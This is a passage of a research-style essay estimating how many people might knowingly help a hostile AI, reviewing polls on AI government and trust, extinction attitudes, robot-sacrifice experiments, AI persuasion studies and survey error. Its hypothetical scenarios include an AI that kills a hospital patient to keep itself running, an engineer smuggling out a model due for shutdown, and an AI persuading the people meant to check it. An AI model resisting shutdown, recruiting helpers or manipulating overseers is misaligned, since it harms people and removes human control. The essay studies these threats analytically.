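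Support ranged from 66 per cent in Spain to 31 per cent in the United Kingdom. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60 per cent of Americans were against. These national figures are rough because the 2,769 respondents came from opt-in panels in 11 countries, or about 250 per country. Even random samples of this size would have a margin of error of about six points.

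The university changed both the question and the list of countries between 2019 and 2021, so the results are not evidence that support doubled. In the United Kingdom, which was in both surveys, about one in three people favoured AI decisions in 2019, and the share had hardly changed by 2021.

The 2021 respondents were less keen on machines when the decision was about themselves. Only a third wanted an AI rather than a civil servant to decide on their welfare payments or a work visa, a quarter preferred one for granting a mortgage, and 8 per cent would choose a robot over a human for a medical test. If half of Europeans really thought algorithms wise enough to legislate, more of them should have trusted one with a benefit claim. A respondent loses nothing by giving away a politician's seat, and the answer expresses an opinion of politicians.

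AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) found that 77 per cent of more than 1,000 Dutch respondents were unlikely to ask an AI tool for advice on parties, candidates or election issues. In the 2019 survey, about one in three Dutch respondents favoured letting an AI make important decisions for the country. The two polls were six years apart and used different samples, but people seem more willing to approve of AI government in the abstract than to let AI help them choose a party.

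### Young Americans and an AI lawmaker

In the autumn of 2025, the polling company Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 in the United States. It found that 41 per cent would give AI government power, while 49 per cent were opposed and 10 per cent were unsure (*41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*). Thirty-six per cent would let an AI determine the rights of individuals and families, and 35 per cent would let one control the world's largest militaries.

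Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording of the three questions, each of which opens with a reason to say yes. The lawmaking question begins by saying that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials, agencies and politicians. The rights question begins by saying that many are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. The military question mentions the war in Ukraine and says that the AI would have "the express purpose of reducing the number of people who die from war". None of the questions mentions a drawback. All three proposals begin with "If AI continues to improve", so respondents were judging a better system than any that existed.

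Introductions like these usually raise agreement, but measuring by how much would require asking a comparable group the same question in neutral words. The Washington Times (2025) made the result look more reliable than it was by quoting the lawmaking question only from "If AI continues to improve" onwards, which left out the remark about unhappy Americans.

The poll's sponsor, the Heartland Institute, is a free-market think tank, and the toplines credit the poll jointly to a website called StoppingSocialism.com. Donald Kendal, who directs the institute's work on emerging issues, called the results "stunning" and evidence of "an AI strong man mentality" among the young. A high number supported the sponsor's warning. This doesn't make the answers false, and Rasmussen published its questions in full, but 41 per cent is better read as what a leading question can produce than as a neutral measurement.

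Strong support was much lower, at about 20 per cent for AI control of policy and 15 per cent for each of the other two proposals. Some of that will be real enthusiasm, but some may come from careless or joking answers, which a question about giving a computer control of every large army might well attract.

The same pollster and sponsor got a very different impression from likely voters of all ages. In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence*, 72 per cent were concerned about AI, and 77 per cent would support a law requiring developers to design it to protect constitutional rights.

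### Fear and distrust of AI

Other polls find more worry than trust. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a survey of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025, 69 per cent were concerned about "AI dominating humans". About four in ten were extremely concerned (21 per cent) or very concerned (20 per cent), 28 per cent were somewhat concerned, and a quarter were not concerned at all. The survey offered no answer between "somewhat" and "not at all", so people who were only slightly uneasy probably chose "somewhat".

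*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents a May 2026 poll of 1,048 US adults by the research company Morning Consult. Thirty-six per cent did not trust AI at all, up from 27 per cent the previous August. Another 27 per cent trusted it "a little". Laughlin combines these groups to say that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, which is a harsh description of the people who chose "a little". The rise in outright distrust is more informative, and it happened while a growing share of Americans used chatbots.

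About half of people trust their chatbot, while a third of Americans have no trust in AI at all. Geography explains part of this difference. Morning Consult also tracks net trust in ChatGPT, the share of people who trust it minus the share who don't, in 28 countries. The score was 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India, against 18 in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom and 3 in Canada. Unlike a survey of Americans, a survey that sets its quotas by world population will draw most of its participants from places where people like the technology.

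The results also depend on whether people are judging a specific product or AI in general. Even in the United States, more people trust ChatGPT than distrust it, although trust in "AI" in general is low. A person may be satisfied with the program that helps with their letters and also fear what the industry will build next. An estimate of how many people might follow a hostile AI has to consider both attitudes, since the fear is widespread but a minority may not share it.

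### Why trust is not allegiance

The people who ran the polls mostly interpreted them as judgments of politicians. Diego Rubio, who directed the 2019 European study, linked its result to growing mistrust of governments. Oscar Jonsson, his counterpart in 2021, spoke of a decades-long decline in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast News' *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). Kendal describes young voters as disillusioned with institutions that have failed them. Since only 28 per cent of people trust officials, chatbots would not need especially high levels of trust to score better.

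People could also give these answers because they feel excluded from politics. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2024 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Among people who felt they had a say in what government does, 69 per cent reported high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22 per cent of those who felt they had none. If people in the second group prefer an algorithm, a government that listened to them might regain their trust without any change in their opinion of AI.

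Pollsters could test this by asking some respondents about giving parliamentary seats to a panel of doctors instead of an algorithm. Participants in the Global Dialogues trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. If the doctors got as much support as the algorithm, the appeal of the proposal would lie in removing the politicians. If the algorithm got clearly more, that would be a sign of real attachment to AI.

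The questions also describe an AI that holds power lawfully. Rasmussen asked about a "proposal" to transfer authority and a revision of the Constitution, and IE University asked about reallocating seats. Albania's government has already done something similar, appointing a chatbot named Diella as a minister in 2025, according to Project Liberty. A citizen who approves of Diella is accepting a decision of the Albanian government. That citizen would have no obvious reason to support a chatbot that seized a ministry against the government's orders, which a committed follower would have to do.

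Trust in a chatbot also depends on expecting it to act in one's best interests, and evidence that it is harming people would show that expectation to be wrong. Patients who learn that a surgeon they trusted has been poisoning people are more likely to feel betrayed than to become accomplices. Allegiance to an AI would have to survive a similar discovery, and none of these polls asked what respondents would do after making one.

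Other polls also seem to show people relying on chatbots more than feeling devoted to them. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, most participants in the fourth Global Dialogue did not believe that AI genuinely cares about them. In the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), nearly half of Americans preferred an AI that solves technical problems efficiently to one designed to imitate human conversation and empathy.

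However, a person who thinks an AI is wiser than any official may take its defiance of a government as a sign that the officials are mistaken, in which case learning of it would not destroy their trust and might strengthen it. Such people are probably among the strong supporters in the Rasmussen poll, but the poll question was about a lawful transfer of power, so the results can't separate them from supporters who are just tired of Congress.

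### Who would believe the warning?

People would stop trusting an AI that turned on humans only if they found out. Most of them would have to hear it from governments, journalists or the company that built the system, and many people believe none of these. Morning Consult asked Americans whether they trusted various institutions to use AI responsibly. The share who said yes minus the share who said no was minus 28 points for the federal government, minus 22 for news organisations and minus 14 for AI companies. The poll didn't measure whether people would believe a warning about an AI, but institutions with these ratings would have trouble convincing the public of one.

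The accused AI system might also be giving users its own version of events. In the Global Dialogues, 44.5 per cent of participants said they felt more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and 4.8 per cent said they felt less certain. Someone who suspects that the government is lying about a chatbot could ask the chatbot and become sure that the government is lying.

Doctors and public research institutions rank above chatbots for trust in the Global Dialogues, so a warning from them might be more widely believed than one from a minister. The widespread fear of AI domination would also make a warning easier to believe, since people who already expect a disaster need less persuading that one has begun. Much would also depend on what the AI did, because an open attack would leave less room for doubt than a power cut that officials blame on an AI.

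Most people who keep a hostile AI running because they think the accusations are invented would be dupes rather than committed followers, since they don't know that it is acting against human interests. They would be more confident than the office manager who rents it a server, who is also a dupe. But a disbeliever would count as a committed follower if they knew that a court had ordered the system's shutdown, thought the court was corrupt and hid a copy out of conviction, for the same reason as the engineer who knew of the deletion order.

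## Questions and experiments that set AI against people

Someone can trust a chatbot's judgement, or want people to treat it kindly, without having to choose between it and another person. Questions in which the AI gains and people lose come closer to measuring committed followers. Few such questions exist, and most are about robots or human extinction rather than an AI that has turned on people.

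### Asking people outright

No good survey seems to have asked people whether they would side with an AI against other humans, or whether they would accept AI replacing humanity. Pollsters don't publish everything they ask, so an unpublished one may exist.

The closest published question is Rasmussen's about giving an AI control of the world's largest militaries, but its wording made yes seem the humane answer. The poll's results by group also make it weak evidence of loyalty to AI. The religion website Beliefnet reports that 55 per cent of young conservatives supported AI control of most public policy, compared with 41 per cent of the whole sample, although conservatives have generally been more sceptical of AI. Their support may have reflected opposition to the officials the AI would replace.

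### People who would not mind extinction

Someone who doesn't think human extinction would be bad has one less reason to refuse a hostile AI. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 US adults whether human extinction would be bad or not bad. 143 (78 per cent) said it would be bad and 40 said it would not. The question allowed only these two answers, so people who would welcome extinction had to give the same answer as people who were indifferent to it.

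In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) separated the two groups by asking three online samples whether extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, good or neither. The table shows the percentages.

| Sample | People | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first survey | 185 | 68.6 | 24.9 | 6.5 |
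| United States, second survey | 251 | 66.1 | 27.1 | 6.8 |
| China | 143 | 69.9 | 21.0 | 9.1 |

Only 12, 17 and 13 people answered "good", so most of those who don't call extinction bad are indifferent. The two US samples together give 6.7 per cent. They weren't random samples, but if they had been, the margin of error would be just over two points. Some of those who answered "good" may also have been joking or careless.

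Schubert and colleagues also asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. About 17 per cent of a British sample and 12 per cent of an American one did not put them in that order. When the victims were zebras, about 10 per cent of the British and 8 per cent of the Americans still gave some other order. It is harder to think of a motive for that, so the zebra figures give a hint of how many people might have answered carelessly. Among Oxford students, 34 per cent departed from the expected order for humans. Some of them may have reasoned, without any hostility to people, that a ruined world would be worse for its survivors than no world at all.

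Pessimism seems to explain part of the indifference. In the sample of 183, Schubert and colleagues found that the better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be. The correlation was 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Someone who expects humans to make a mess of the world may find an AI victory acceptable without feeling anything for AI.

Neither group of researchers told people that AI would replace humanity, and it isn't clear how that would have changed the answers. One of the objections to extinction that participants in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues endorsed most strongly was that it would destroy all human progress. That objection might be weaker if machines preserved human science and art. But some people who were indifferent to extinction might object if an AI killed people, because that would be a crime, unlike an asteroid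 strike.

If 6.7 per cent of US adults really thought human extinction would be good, that would be about 18 million people, and clearly that many people are not working to bring it about. The number of committed followers could still be higher than this figure, because someone can follow an AI without wanting anyone to die. For example, an engineer who smuggles out a model that is due to be shut down may hope that humanity flourishes alongside it.

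### Sacrificing a robot to save people

An experiment led by Sari Nijssen of Radboud University in the Netherlands and Markus Paulus of LMU Munich asked people to weigh a machine's survival against human lives. Participants read about a group of injured people and said whether they would put one individual at risk to save them. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot or a robot that was clearly a machine. Some participants first read a story that presented the robot as compassionate, or as having perceptions, experiences and thoughts of its own.

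Participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot the more human it seemed. LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019) reports that after reading about the robot's feelings, "many" said they would rather sacrifice injured people. It gives no percentage, and neither does Radboud University's *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), so "many" could mean a tenth of the participants or most of them.

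The main finding is a comparison between robots, so it doesn't show how often people preferred a robot to humans. In a hypothetical example consistent with the published comparison, 95 out of 100 people would sacrifice the plain machine and 80 would sacrifice the robot with feelings. The story about feelings would then quadruple the number who spared the robot, from 5 to 20, but 80 out of 100 would still save the humans.

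Participants who spared the robot also didn't necessarily prefer it to the injured people. Many people refuse to sacrifice one human to save several because they think it's wrong to use anyone that way, and this isn't usually seen as siding against the several. A participant who believed the story about the robot's feelings may have applied the same principle to it. The robot also had a history and a personality, while the injured people were anonymous. Stories about the injured people might have made participants more willing to sacrifice the robot.

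The rescue robot had also done nothing wrong. A description of feelings that makes people pity a rescue robot could make them more afraid of a powerful AI that had escaped. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 per cent of the US public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 per cent disagreed.

Acting on a preference for the robot might be illegal. Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, argues that current legal systems put human life first and sometimes require people to protect it, so hesitating to sacrifice a robot could be a crime. He suggests that manufacturers might have to mark humanoid robots so that people can tell them apart from humans in an emergency. He also describes a philosophical argument for saving the robot. If intelligence or the capacity for experience gives a being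 its moral importance, a robot with more of these than a human might deserve to be saved first, and at least one philosopher defends that position. Someone who accepted this argument could side with a machine out of principle rather than fondness.

### Denying that the robot has a mind

Other experiments suggest that people withdraw their sympathy from a robot when it becomes inconvenient. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine robots that matched humans perfectly in body and mind. In one experiment with 204 participants, those who believed they were looking at photographs of advanced robots expected to feel less comfortable in the robots' company than those who were told the same photographs showed humans. In interviews, most people said they preferred humans even after the researchers assured them that the robots would be indistinguishable.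 Many said that being a living organism has value in itself.

De Freitas and colleagues also found that participants who read about robots working in hazardous environments were less likely to believe that the robots could understand being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them. The researchers compare this to how meat-eaters play down the minds of the animals they eat. Nijssen's participants had nothing to gain from denying the robot's feelings, but people whose own safety depended on shutting an AI down would have a strong motive to deny that it had feelings.

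Some participants in *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), a study of reactions to robot abuse, quickly dismissed the moral question. One wrote that "there is no moral involvement, this is simply a machine". Even participants with more progressive moral views rejected special protection for a spider-shaped robot and treated damage to it as a question of property.

But seeing a machine harmed can also create sympathy for it. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found that participants thought a robot was more capable of feeling pain if someone had deliberately harmed it. It found no evidence that the effect was stronger when the robot could detect and simulate emotions. However, Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* reports Wieringa's finding that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot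 that pretends to suffer. If the same holds for software, a video of engineers wiping a model while it begged them to stop might win it sympathisers, including people who had never thought about AI sentience.

### Choices that cost nothing

Nijssen's participants only described what they would do, and the extinction surveys only asked for opinions. None of these studies involved an actual injury, a destroyed robot or a court case.

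Answers of this kind are still good evidence about what raises or lowers sympathy. If researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of a robot, any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the descriptions. The Nijssen experiment therefore supports the claim that attributing feelings to a machine makes people more reluctant to sacrifice it. The answers can also show which principles people are willing to endorse.

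Answers to hypothetical dilemmas are poor evidence of how many people would side with an AI in practice. Someone who chooses to spare a robot over a person in a survey might still pull an injured stranger from a burning car without thinking about the robot. Hypothetical dilemmas also remove most of the options that people have in real life, such as calling for help, trying to save both or walking away.

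Hypothetical answers may not give an upper bound on how many people would side with an AI. Most people are probably no more willing to act than they say they are, since acting is harder than talking, but there could be exceptions. Someone who honestly says they would never help a hostile AI might do so after a year of daily conversation with it, especially if the help began with small favours. Others may know they would help and keep it to themselves.

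Researchers can also ask about benefits for an AI without mentioning any loss to people. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 49% of the public would grant an AI with subjective experience "computing rights", such as access to energy and maintenance. Granting these rights doesn't imply taking energy from anyone else. Support might be much lower if respondents were told that the same electricity could keep a hospital open.

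### An AI that argues better than experts

An AI could try to persuade people to side with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well current systems change people's opinions. The researchers work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

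In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with either an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. They did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader shifted people's ratings than the control conversation did.

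| Persuader | Preparation | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | The tournament and four days' notice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 |
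| AI | Instructions to rely on information | about 13 |

Everyone except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did convincingly better than the AI.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. People were also very bad at noticing when their partner gave them false information.

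In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

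Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments responded. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were not detectably more generous with a new £1 bonus four and a half months later.

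### From policy and charity to changing sides

It is debatable whether this is relevant to people who might turn against other humans, but there is a reasonable case that it is. The AI changed people's minds as well as strengthening opinions they already held. Among those who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. Since false claims worked about as well as true ones, an AI could also invent grievances against the people trying to shut it down. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong objectives might persuade the people whose job is to check it.

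An AI can also talk to very many people. If, as a purely illustrative rate, one person in a million became a follower after a single conversation, an AI that talked to 100 million people would gain 100 followers. An experiment with a few thousand participants would probably miss an effect that rare. Repeated conversations might have a stronger or longer-lasting effect than one, but none of these experiments tested that.

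The first objection is that the AI was asking people to help children, which almost everybody approves of, and that this could cost them at most a pound they had just received. A committed follower of an AI would have to risk prison, and perhaps other people's lives, for a cause that nearly everyone they know finds abhorrent. A skilled fundraiser who can persuade someone to give a pound to charity can't necessarily persuade the same person to betray their country.

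The participants also didn't know that they were talking to an AI, while a committed follower has to know. That difference alone may not matter much, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. But learning that the AI is acting against humans would give people a reason to distrust everything it told them, and nobody has measured how persuasive an AI remains after that.

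The case against seems stronger as far as committed followers are concerned. The experiments are better evidence that an AI could create sympathisers and dupes, because both require only a change of belief. They did not measure how many dupes would go on helping after learning the truth. The effects also faded, which suggests that an AI would have to keep talking to the people it had won over.

### What a better question would ask

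A direct survey could avoid most of these problems with one carefully written scenario. Respondents might read that an AI called Orion cut the power to a hospital to keep itself running, killing a patient named Maria Lopez, a retired bus driver with two grandchildren. A court has ordered Orion shut down. Orion admits what it did and says it would do the same again. It asks the respondent to hide a copy of it on their computer, and anyone caught doing so faces up to five years in prison.

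The details about Maria Lopez give people as much reason to think about the victim as about the machine, which Nijssen's anonymous casualties did not. Because of the confession, people can't justify helping by saying that they think the accusation is a lie. The prison sentence adds a penalty for saying yes, although only an imaginary one.

The answers should include hiding the copy, reporting the request to the authorities, and refusing to help either side. Without the last option, people who distrust both Orion and the government would have to pick one, and some would pick Orion. Respondents who choose to hide the copy should then explain why, to help distinguish those who acted out of conviction from those who acted out of fear or hope of a reward.

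Researchers could also put money at stake in a similar choice, using a bonus like the one in the Save the Children experiment. Participants would talk to a chatbot and then decide whether to have it deleted or keep it running, knowing that keeping it would cost another participant their £1 bonus. Losing £1 is far less serious than losing a life, but participants would be choosing between an AI and a real person, who would actually lose the money.

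The survey also needs a control question. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, would read the same story with Orion as a company run by people. In this version, the company cut the power, Maria Lopez died, a court ordered the company to close, and its directors want the respondent to hide the files that would let them start again. Some people would defy a court for almost anyone, and others tick strange answers for fun. Both groups should be about equally common in each half, so the difference in support between the halves would measure how much was due to Orion being an AI.

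If 5 per cent would hide the AI and 3 per cent would hide the company's files, the difference would be two percentage points. With 1,000 people in each half, its margin of error would be about 1.7 points, so even in this survey it would be barely distinguishable from zero. The difference could also be negative if some people would protect a human organisation but not an AI.

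## Why surveys cannot count very rare commitments

Committed followers may be far too rare for the Orion survey to detect. If only one person in a thousand would knowingly help a hostile AI, most people who say yes in a survey will have done so by mistake, as a joke, or to finish quickly and collect a reward. Surveying more people doesn't remove these false answers.

### Why most of the yeses would be false

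The share of respondents who say yes depends on how many people really hold the view and on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real holders who admit to it. The false-positive rate is the share of everyone else who say yes anyway. The formula is:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Suppose 0.1 per cent of people would side with a hostile AI and all of them say so in a survey, while 2 per cent of everyone else wrongly give the same answer. Among 1,000 respondents, one real supporter and about 20 other people would say yes. The observed share would be about 2.1 per cent, and fewer than 5 per cent of those who said yes would be real supporters. If the AI had no supporters, the observed share would be 2.0 per cent, and nobody reading the poll could tell the two cases apart.

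The same error rate barely affects a poll on a common view. If 40 per cent of people really favour legal rights for AI, wrong answers from 2 per cent of the others raise the poll's figure by only 1.2 points.

Researchers who know both error rates can work backwards:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this recovers the true 0.1 per cent only because the false-positive rate is assumed to be exactly 2 per cent. If the researchers knew only that the rate was between 1 and 3 per cent, a result of 2.1 per cent would fit any true share from zero to about 1.1 per cent. The detection floor is the true share below which researchers cannot distinguish sincere answers from careless, joking or fraudulent ones. Here it is about 1 per cent, ten times the share they are looking for. If only half of the real supporters admitted their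 view, the floor would roughly double.

Chance adds to the uncertainty, because a result of 2.1 per cent from 1,000 respondents has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. A hundred times as many respondents would cut it to about 0.09, but the researchers would still not know whether the false-positive rate was 1 per cent or 3. A control question, such as the version of the Orion story about a company, can estimate that rate only if it gets as many wrong answers as the AI version. A story about a rebellious AI may get more joke answers than one about a company's files.

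Even a survey without errors cannot rule out a very small share of supporters. If the true share is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen people include no supporter is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 1,000 people answered without error and all said no, the true share could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or about 800,000 US adults. To rule out a share above one in a million, pollsters would need about three million interviews without a single yes, even a mistaken one.

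### How often people claim the impossible

In a 2013 poll, 4 per cent of Americans said they believed that lizard people control society. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "lizardman's constant" for the few per cent who will agree to almost anything in a poll. Despite the name, the rate varies a great deal with the sample and the question.

Researchers can measure how often people give false answers by asking about things that almost nobody has done. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a February 2022 experiment in which an opt-in survey asked people whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve per cent of adults under 30 and 24 per cent of those who said they were Hispanic answered yes. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to zero. Many of these respondents may not have been young or Hispanic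 either, since people who take surveys only for the reward may claim whatever identity helps them qualify.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) reports a larger test by the same organisation. In November 2024, 10 per cent of 11,114 opt-in respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8 per cent said they had served on a rare class of icebreaker. Six per cent said they used a social network that Pew had made up, and 9 per cent said they had received money from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Eighteen per cent gave at least one of these answers. If the errors had been independent, the total would have been about 29 per cent, so many respondents must have given more than one.

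That makes some of them easy to catch. Before screening, 7 per cent of Mercer's sample said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. After he removed everyone who had failed a trap question, 1 per cent did. But people still tended to pick whichever answer came first: moving an answer to the top of the list raised its share by an average of 7 points before the screening and 3 points after it. If everyone had read the questions carefully, the order would have made almost no difference.

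Another method made the sample worse. When Mercer kept only the respondents whose names and addresses matched a national voter file, the proportion who said yes to nearly everything rose to 12 per cent. About half of the respondents had declined to give their details, and most of these were sincere. A person who would hide a copy of an AI from the police would presumably withhold an address too, so this method could discard the people a survey was looking for.

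Probability samples do much better because people can't sign themselves up. In an earlier Pew comparison that Mercer cites, between 1 and 2 per cent of respondents on such panels said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, against 8 per cent of opt-in respondents. Polls on Holocaust denial show how much the sampling method can matter. In December 2023, The Economist and the polling company YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). Pew put the same statement to its randomly recruited panel, and 3 per cent of adults under 30 agreed. Even some of those may have been confused, since Pew considers the wording ambiguous and notes that people tend to agree with statements when unsure.

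False answers can also create an apparent public-health emergency. In June 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 39 per cent of Americans had used cleaning products dangerously in the previous month, for instance by washing food with bleach (Litman and Rosen, *No, Americans Are Not Gargling Bleach*). Litman, Rosen and colleagues then asked nearly 1,400 people about swallowing such products and about impossible events, such as having recently had a fatal heart attack (*Did People Really Drink Bleach to Prevent COVID-19?*, 2023). Respondents who gave careless or impossible answers made 80 to 90 per cent of the reports of swallowing cleaner, and people who had misread the question made the rest.

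Litman and Rosen wrote for CloudResearch, which sells a tool for screening out bad respondents, so they had an interest in the result. But Pew's trap questions support their finding. Litman and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had swallowed cleaner to prevent Covid. Even if none of 1,400 people had, by the rule of three the share among US adults could still be 0.2 per cent, or more than half a million people.

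Even a very low error rate can mislead when the sample is large. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Samantha Luks and Brian Schaffner showed this in 2015, in response to a claim that many noncitizens vote in US elections. They imagined a survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 noncitizens in which one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong citizenship box. About 20 citizens would be recorded as noncitizens. Since most citizens vote in presidential elections, the survey would appear to show a dozen or more noncitizen voters even if there were none. With the same error rate, a poll of 20,000 people could show about 20 who would side with an AI, even if none would.

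### How many Americans support political violence?

Political violence is a useful comparison because it is also rare, illegal and widely condemned. Earlier survey estimates of American support for it ranged from 8 to 40 per cent. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) argue that vague questions and inattentive respondents produced most of that reported support.

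A widely used question from the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason asked how far respondents thought their own party was justified in using violence to advance its political goals. There were five possible answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and analysts counted every answer except "not at all" as support. Someone who chose at random would therefore appear to support violence four times out of five. If nobody supported it but 31 per cent of respondents chose at random, measured support would be 24.8 per cent (0.31 × 0.8). The question also did not define "violence", so one respondent could be thinking of assault and another of murder.

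Westwood and colleagues ran four experiments in 2021 with about 4,900 Democrats and Republicans, starting two days after the attack on the US Capitol. In the first, respondents read about a real case in which a driver hit supporters of the opposing party. In the second and third, they read an invented story about a politically motivated murder in Iowa. They then had to name the state where the attack took place, and the researchers classed those who couldn't as disengaged. The table shows the percentage who called the political attack justified.

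| Experiment | Disengaged share of the sample | Justified, among the disengaged | Justified, among the engaged | Justified, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car attack, January 2021 | 31 | 37.9 | 12.1 | 21.1 |
| Murder, April 2021 | 19 | 33.8 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| Murder, November 2021 | 19 | 28.3 | 5.9 | 10.1 |

This question offered only "justified" and "unjustified", so people who chose at random would have split evenly. When the researchers instead asked whether people supported the killer's actions, and allowed a neutral answer, support among engaged respondents was below 3 per cent in every version of the murder story. In both murder experiments, at least 97 per cent of engaged respondents wanted the suspect charged. Across all measures, the median estimate of support was 2.9 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in the earlier surveys.

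In the fourth experiment, 1,009 people proposed a sentence for a man convicted of a political crime. The crime varied from protesting without a permit to murder. For murder, 2.6 per cent of the respondents who passed a test of engagement chose community service. Few people can sincerely think that a suitable punishment, so the test probably missed some careless answers. In the November experiment, the researchers identified 51 people as trolls from their answers to a question about shark bites, and 17 of them had passed the test by naming the state correctly.

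Careless answers can also distort who appears to hold a view. In the second experiment, the most aggressive respondents were 82 percentage points more likely than the least aggressive to support violence on the older question. With a more precise question and only engaged respondents, the gap was 20 points. Disengaged people had given high answers on both aggression and support for violence, which made the two look more closely linked. A survey that seemed to show young men siding with AI would need the same check, especially since Mercer's trap questions more often flagged people who claimed to be young or male.

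Kalmoe and Mason, in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*, replied that the critique attacked a straw man. Their book had found that, on most questions, only a small minority held violent views. Results ranged from 1 per cent to 80 per cent depending on the question, with the highest figure for the violence of the American Revolution. They also thought the attention check was unfair, because the state was a minor detail in a passage of about 100 words and the critics had mislabelled states in their own appendix. They argued that aggressive people tend both to miss such details and to endorse violence, so excluding everyone who failed the check would discard sincere answers.

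That objection applies to AI as well, since the people most willing to join a hostile AI might be impatient with surveys and fail the checks. In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues answered that besides discarding inattentive people, they had calculated the result under different assumptions about those people's real views. In the November experiment, between 1.8 and 4.2 per cent of engaged respondents supported the murder, allowing for chance. If up to a fifth of the disengaged also truly supported it, the figure for the whole sample could be from 0.9 to 6.9 per cent. With no limit on that share, the upper end rose to 25 per cent.

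Westwood and colleagues have the stronger case about violence, since even 6.9 per cent is well below most earlier estimates, and an independent team using a different attention check also found that inattention inflates support. But their calculation shows that we can learn little from a careful survey about a view that one person in a thousand holds.

Better sampling does not solve the problem of wording. *Life events and change in support for political violence* describes a large, nationally representative survey in which 32.8 per cent of respondents in 2022 and 25.3 per cent in 2023 considered violence usually or always justified for at least one of several political objectives. Counting anyone who agrees with at least one item on a list gives each person several chances to answer wrongly. If a list had ten items and each had an independent error rate of 2 per cent, about 18 per cent of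 people who actually reject all ten would be counted as supporters.

Asking people to explain their answers can expose some of these errors. Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University had an AI interviewer ask respondents why they answered as they did. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (Ohio State IDEA, 2025) reports that far fewer people endorsed violence in his survey than in recent polls. Kennedy (2025) thinks much of the apparent support came from confusion about what the questions meant. Pollsters who asked about siding with an AI could expect similar confusion, because "siding with" might mean anything from defending it online to helping it kill someone.

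### People who hide their views or refuse to answer

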